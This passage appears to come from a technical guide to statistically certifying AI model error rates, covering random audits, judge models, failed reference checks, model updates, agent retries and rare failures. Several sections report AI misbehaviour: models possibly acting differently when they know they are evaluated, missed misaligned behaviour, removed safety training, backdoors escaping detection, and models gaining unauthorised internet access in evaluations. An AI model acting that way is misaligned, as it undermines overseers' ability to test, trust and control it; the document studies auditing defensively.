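A judge that doubles the value of human labels at a 25% target is therefore nearly useless at a 1% target. When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, and a small error in f changes the result more than the violations do. The last two rows also assume far more than 100 human labels, since 100 outputs from such a model would probably contain no violations.

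Their experiments used language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and a chat model whose answers could be unsafe. The judge-based test kept false certificates near the 5% allowance and, when the judge was reliable, rejected far fewer good models than direct checking did. With weaker judges it lost this advantage. Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the violation rate in the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small sets. It usually did better than the judge-based test, especially with poor judges, but neither method did as well as a test with known s and f.

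Lee and colleagues compared a calibrated judge with direct human labelling for estimating how often one model's answers beat another's. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than direct labelling. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85% of the time to have any advantage over direct labelling. A judge that is correct 95% of the time has an advantage only if the evaluated model's true accuracy is between about 6% and 94%, so direct labelling is better for a very good model.

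The guarantee of Feng and colleagues is also weaker than the one from random checks on a record. Their theorem adds terms to the 5% that shrink only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of human-labelled violations, though they describe the guarantee as control of the error at finite sample sizes. They warn that the normal approximation may fail for rare violations and very small calibration sets. The test assumes independent outputs from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a model that changes during the audit.

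When the target rate is low, an auditor can keep the human as the reference and use the judge only to predict losses in the weighted-loss method. The certificate holds even if those predictions are inaccurate.

### Mistakes that the model and the reference share

A larger model can serve as a reference at any hour and is usually more accurate than the smaller model being checked. But if the two were trained on similar data, they may have learned the same false facts, so the larger model's accuracy doesn't show how many of the smaller model's errors it would catch.

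Suppose the model and the reference are each wrong on 400 of the 20,000 outputs, so both are 98% accurate. If their errors are independent, the reference is wrong on about eight of the model's 400 violations, and s is 98%. If both give the same wrong answer in 200 cases, s is 50%. If they give the same wrong answer in all 400, s is zero, no check finds a violation, and the auditor certifies that there are at most 148 violations.

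He can avoid assumptions about shared mistakes by certifying agreement with the reference. An output that agrees with the reference can be wrong only if the reference is wrong too, so

share of wrong outputs ≤ share of disagreements + share of wrong reference answers.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.74% + 2% = 2.74%. The 2% refers to what the reference would answer on the whole record, and the auditor needs separate evidence for it.

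For some purposes, only agreement with the reference matters. Yu and colleagues call it reasonable and necessary for their routing system to measure loss against the reasoning mode's answers rather than the correct answers. But if the reasoning mode were wrong on 10% of questions, a system that disagreed with it on 8% could be wrong on as many as 18%.

Even the result of a physical calculation depends on its settings. Kang and colleagues halved the smearing, a numerical setting that controls how sharply electrons fill the energy levels, in their reference calculation for the lithium interface. The force on one atom changed by 0.389 eV/Å, more than the tolerance of 0.25 eV/Å. A model that perfectly reproduced the reference at one setting would therefore violate the tolerance when checked against the other. The certificate should state the reference's settings along with the tolerance.

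To look for mistakes that the model and the reference share, the auditor has to examine cases in which they agree. He could also send a random tenth of all checks to a human expert, which is about 40 in the running example. If he assumes nothing about the machine reference and the expert makes no mistakes, the chance of finding any given violation is at least 0.2%. If the checks then find no violations, the upper limit is 1,496 violations, or 7.5% of the outputs. The machine's other 360 checks lower this limit only if the auditor has some evidence about the machine's sensitivity.

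### Checks without a result

A reference calculation can also fail to produce a result. Kang and colleagues compared model forces with reference calculations for a block of 432 tungsten atoms. They ran three simulations at steady temperatures and one of a thermal spike, in which 40 atoms at the centre start with much more energy than the rest. When they first saved the data, 27 reference calculations had succeeded, 17 other attempts had failed, two were still running and three had not started.

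The reference calculation may fail most often on the hardest cases. An electronic-structure calculation repeats its steps until the result settles, which tends to be harder for strongly distorted arrangements of atoms. The model is also likely to be wrong on these arrangements. In the spike after 50 femtoseconds, its typical force error was 2.8 times as large in the distorted core as in the surrounding metal.

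Judging by the saving intervals, the steady simulations produced 36 frames, of which 22 had results, and the spike produced 13, of which five had results. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because Kang and colleagues don't say which frames failed. Up to five of the eight spike frames without results may have been unfinished or not yet started. They state that their comparison includes only geometries with successful reference calculations.

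In an audit, ignoring checks where the reference gives no answer can make the certificate false. Suppose the reference can't process 1,000 of the 20,000 outputs, and all 1,000 are violations. If the auditor checks 400 outputs at random, about 20 checks fail and the other 380 find no violations. If he drops the failed checks, he certifies at most 148 violations when there are at least 1,000.

Kang and colleagues require the auditor to complete an unresolved check or handle it conservatively. He can try to complete it by allowing more computing time or using a second reference, following a rule he fixed in advance. If the check remains unresolved, he can count it as a detection. The bound remains valid because every violation selected for checking still counts, and an unresolved check on a correct output has the same effect as a false alarm. But a single unresolved check voids the zero-detection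 certificate. With λ = ln 2, 20 unresolved checks and no other detections give a limit of 1,677 violations, or 8.4% of the record.

He can treat failures more leniently only if they are unrelated to the outputs, as when a server goes down at random. A failure rate of 5% then has the same effect as a sensitivity of 0.95 and raises the zero-detection limit from 148 to 156. He needs evidence that the failures are unrelated to the outputs, such as server logs, and clean results from the other checks can't provide it.

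He can also bound the two groups separately if the output itself determines whether the reference can process it. With 2.5% of the error allowance for each group, he certifies at most 182 violations among the outputs that the reference can process and at most 1,746 outputs that it can't. The total, 1,928, is higher than 1,677, but the customer learns that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second group. If the system can recognise such outputs before the draw, it can refuse them.

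## What the certificate says about later use

In the running example, a record with no detections contains at most 148 violations, with 95% confidence. A customer who wants to keep using the model will ask about the next 20,000 outputs, which the certificate doesn't cover because the auditor has not tossed a coin for any of them.

### From the record to the next output

The checks also limit how error-prone the model was while it produced the record. Let θ_t be the probability that output t is a violation, given everything that happened before it. A check finds a violation at output t with probability pθ_t. A gambler can bet on every output that this won't happen, and each time he is right his capital grows by the factor 1/(1 − pθ_t). By Ville's inequality, as long as no check has found a violation,

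the sum of θ_t over the record < ln(1/η)/p ≈ 149.8,

with 95% confidence. The average θ_t over the 20,000 outputs was therefore below 0.75%, but this is still a statement about the past. To say anything about later outputs, the auditor has to add an assumption.

The usual assumption is a stable error rate, meaning that every output, past or future, has the same probability θ of being a violation, independently of the others. The auditor can split the 5% risk of a wrong bound, using 2.5% to limit θ to 0.92% and 2.5% to cover chance variation in later outputs. This gives at most about 210 violations among the next 20,000 outputs.

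Alternatively, the auditor can assume that the probability of the next output being a violation is at most q after every possible history. Outputs may then depend on each other, and the error rate may vary as long as it never exceeds q. With q = 0.92%, the next 20,000 outputs again contain at most about 210 violations, with 97.5% confidence. But he can't get q from the record, because the checks bound only an average over the histories that actually occurred. For example, the model described at the beginning has a 5% chance of going wrong at the start of a run, and if it does, it fails on every output. Its average error rate is 5%, but after one violation the next output is certain to be a violation too, so q can't be below 100%.

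### How new inputs or an update end the inference

A model's error rate can rise without any change to the model if the questions get harder. Suppose it errs on 0.2% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones. If a tenth of the questions are hard, its error rate is 0.68%. If half are hard next month, the rate rises to 2.6%. The certificate is still true of the old record, but it's a poor guide to the new month's error rate.

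Updates change a model more abruptly, and the customer may not hear of them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Four models were audited in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check.

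A provider might also serve a different model under the same name. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this from the returned text alone. The test measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the claimed model. A different temperature or system prompt shifts these values for the whole batch, so the test first removes that shift. A substitute model also writes individual responses that remain unusual at every temperature, and the test then looks for those.

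An auditor should therefore log the model version with every output. If a record spans an update, its limit is weak evidence about the current version's error rate, so that version needs a new record with its own error allowance.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, later published at the ICLR 2025 conference, turned the search for such changes into a betting game. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, tries to tell the two models' scores apart. If the original model's answer scores b and the current one's b′, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

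(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The values of φ stay between −½ and ½, so the gambler's capital can't fall below zero. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average and he can't expect to gain. The tolerance ε allows for small differences. If no permitted φ separates the two models by more than ε on average, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The auditor reports a change when the capital reaches 1/η.

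The researchers removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them and saved ten altered versions of each. Using up to 2,000 answers per test, they detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They caution that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

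The η in the shift test limits false alarms, not missed changes, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the model is the same. The containment test by Usama and Qadir, described earlier, tests the opposite hypothesis, so passing it is evidence that few decisions changed. The shift test also can't detect whether users have started asking different questions, because the auditor chooses the prompts.

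In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitor a single stream of inputs or outputs and compare it with a small sample from before any change. Their gambler revises his guess about the kind of change as data arrive, and he receives a new dollar at every step, so he still has money to bet if the change comes late. In three real datasets, one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, their method detected shifts faster than fixed measures did at the same rate of false alarms.

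Zhou and colleagues guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm, which is different from a 5% error allowance. With a threshold of 1/α, that average is at least 1/α observations, so a threshold of 20 could allow an average of one false alarm every 20 outputs. To average at most one in 20,000 outputs, the auditor needs a threshold of 20,000. The guarantee is only approximate for a finite comparison sample, although samples of 30 were enough in their experiments. They treat tests that send prompts to a model as outside their scope, so their results don't show which approach detects a change in a language model sooner.

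Neither approach replaces continued random checks, because a shift in text doesn't necessarily mean more errors, and errors can increase without a visible shift. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases some product changes based on evaluation scores alone and tests the others on users. When the scores stopped predicting real outcomes only for the releases not tested on users, a monitor based on the user tests detected the problem in just 1.7% of runs. Labelled outcomes from a random sample of those releases provide the missing evidence. In the running example, a rise in the violation rate from 0.5% to 3% shortens the average wait to detect a violation from 10,000 outputs to about 1,700.

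### Tasks of several steps

The gap between an audit and later use widens when an AI agent can try a long task repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent with a clean record on the milestone tests described earlier. They ask how likely it is to complete the whole task if it later gets B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

The answer depends on what a failure costs. With four milestones and ten failed attempts at each, the record supports a completion probability of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for these numbers of attempts:

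| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| starts again from the beginning | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted bound |
| keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The 169 comes from a counting argument. If every failure resets the task, the agent has to pass all four milestones in a row. This run of four can end at attempt 4, 5 and so on up to B, so it has B − 3 possible positions. At each position, the probability that all four attempts succeed is at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, where p_i is the chance of passing milestone i. Adding these up gives

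P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄.

The forty failures limit the product to about 1 in 16,600, which is the earlier limit for a single run. Since 166/16,600 is 1%, B − 3 can be at most 166.

The sum is slightly too high because a successful run can start only at the beginning or just after a failure, not at every attempt. A computer search over all success probabilities compatible with the record corrects for this and extends the limit to 185 attempts.

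If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among the B attempts. Four successes can be placed among ten attempts in 210 ways, whereas an unbroken run of four has only seven possible positions. At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, which the record does not rule out, the agent completes the task within ten attempts with probability 0.8% and within eleven with probability 1.2%. With 169 attempts, it would almost certainly finish. By the same counting argument, a single checkpoint after the second milestone reduces the permitted number of attempts from 169 to 20.

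The difference grows with the number of attempts. To certify a completion probability of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests if failures reset the task and about 16 million if progress is kept.

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent's chances of success in real use are never higher than its success rates at the prepared milestones, whatever has happened before. A limit on the average chance isn't enough, for the same reason as with single outputs. The audit doesn't test this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its failures, if attempts share a hidden cause, or if the prepared starting points are harder than those the agent reaches by itself. The model also assumes that the agent can't bypass a milestone.

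The agent might also behave differently in a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment missed.

### Using only the outputs with the highest scores

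A low average error rate doesn't protect a user who picks the outputs the model rates highest, because the errors may be concentrated among them. In the running example, all 148 permitted violations could have the highest scores in the record, and a user who took the top 148 outputs would get only violations. If he picked the highest-scoring output from each batch of 100, about 52% of his picks could be wrong, even though only 0.74% of all outputs are violations.

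Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study this problem in design searches, where a model scores many candidate materials or neural networks and an experiment or full calculation would reveal their true quality. They prove that if the model overrates a share r of all candidates, the probability that the top-scoring candidate in a pool of K is overrated can be on the order of Kr, up to 1. Even a model whose errors average zero overrates the candidates it scores highest, by an amount that can grow with the square root of ln K.

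Suppose a model picks one winner from each pool of 100 candidates, and an auditor wants at most 1% of the winners to be wrong. If the auditor samples ordinary candidates, he has to show that their error rate is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 checks with no errors. If he checks only the winners, about 300 such checks are enough. An auditor of a language model can do the same by counting an output as accepted only when the user has picked it, and then tossing the coin to decide whether to check it.

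Showing that each pick is close to the best in its pool is harder. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is excellent but gets a low score. It appears in about 1% of pools of 100, and the user misses it every time. The auditor has to examine around 10,000 candidates to expect to see one. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit that certifies a failure rate below ρ needs a number of reference calls at least proportional to K/ρ in the worst case, even if it is adaptive and has full information about the model's scores. This bound holds if the audit has at least an even chance of passing a particular model whose mistakes are harmless. Their own method, which compares a fresh candidate with the winner of a separate pool, comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

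In 432 tests with known answers, model rankings from this kind of audit agreed closely with those from actual searches (correlations of 0.80 to 0.99). For rankings by R², a common measure of predictive accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33. An audit's result no longer applies once developers retrain the model or the candidates change.

### Choosing a configuration after the audit

Developers often audit several versions of a system, with different prompts or settings, and then deploy the one with the best result. Like repeated attempts, this raises the chance of a false certificate, so the auditor has to divide the allowed chance of one among the versions. With 27 versions and a 1% target, each needs 627 clean checks instead of 299. It is usually less work to pick the best version from the first set of results and then audit only that one, with 299 fresh checks.

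Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured the effect on real data. They compared methods for answering school mathematics problems with a language model, such as taking a majority vote over several sampled solutions. For each of 3,000 random selections of 150 problems, they picked the method with the fewest errors and calculated an ordinary 95% upper limit on its error rate. The method's error rate on the remaining problems exceeded that limit in about 8% of cases when the methods differed only in the number of samples, and in up to 22.5% when prompts and other settings also varied.

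Li and Long's certificate remains valid whichever configuration the developer chooses and whenever he stops. Choosing among M configurations adds a term ln M/n to their formula, where n is the number of labelled examples. They prove that, in the worst case, no valid certificate can avoid a term of this order, but in small audits it is a minor part of the total. With three configurations and 256 examples without an error, the certificate gives an upper limit of 7.0% on the error rate. The numerator of the formula is then about 18.7, of which the choice accounts for 1.1 and the 5% allowance for 3.0. Most of the rest comes from keeping the certificate valid at all times. They report that another time-uniform method gave tighter limits in their larger audits.

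The developer also has to list the configurations in advance. If he thinks of a new one after seeing the results, he needs fresh data to certify it.

### Rare and severe failures

By the formula for a clean audit, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean checks. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that this kind of testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, for example, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also concluded that models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults don't remove the need for excessive testing.

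Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

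One reply is that tests are rarely the only evidence. A design review, a proof or experience with an earlier version may already make a system credible. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability to the claim that the system never fails in a certain way, and assumes that otherwise it fails at least once in a million uses. By Bayes' theorem, he needs this many clean tests to be 95% sure:

| Probability of "never fails" before testing | Clean tests needed |
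|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior evidence therefore saves much testing only if it is already strong. In the last row, the conclusion depends entirely on that evidence, so a customer who doesn't accept the engineer's prior has no reason to accept the result.

A count of violations also does not measure their severity. If the largest possible loss on one output is $1 million, a clean record in the running example is still consistent with losses of up to $148 million. The auditor can reduce this figure by checking every payment above $10,000 and each of the others with probability 2%. If he finds no violation, the possible loss falls to $1.48 million.

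He can't do this when severe failures look like ordinary outputs beforehand. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had to search roughly 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One of these, from January, wasn't discovered until August. A random 2% sample would have contained more than 9 million transcripts and had a 92% chance of missing all four cases.

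### Reading a published claim

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said it found no clearly concerning misuse in a partly random sample of chat transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, and produced around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human turn, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read a sample made up of the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts.

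The random sample supports a bound only for the group it came from. If the 30 were a simple random sample of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, the formula for finite batches gives at most 34 cases of misuse among the 378, or 9%, with 95% confidence. This limit is weak, and the group is important because, as the Risk Report acknowledges, a malicious person could probably have obtained a red-teaming job. Even a random sample of 30 from all 133 million exchanges would have shown only, with the same confidence, that there were at most 12.6 million cases.

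The evidence about the remaining contractor traffic comes from the screening, not the sample. Suppose Sonnet 5 flags each case of misuse with probability at least 50%, whatever happened before, and staff recognise every case they read. The 62 harmless transcripts then support a limit of four cases of misuse. If the probability is only 5%, the limit is 58. Without evidence about this probability, the transcripts don't support any limit.

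To check such a reading, a customer needs six facts:

| Fact needed | What The Next Web reports |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule | 30 red-teaming transcripts "chosen at random", no further details |
| Sample size | 30, plus all 62 flagged transcripts from outside red teaming and Anthropic's own teams |
| Reference | Anthropic's staff, with no figure for how often they miss misuse |
| Tolerance | "clearly concerning misuse", with no exact definition |
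| Period | May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Error allowance | none stated; the bounds above use 5% |

The tolerance matters here because staff also found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends. If a stricter definition made one of the 30 sampled transcripts a violation, the limit for the red-teaming group would rise from 34 to 54.
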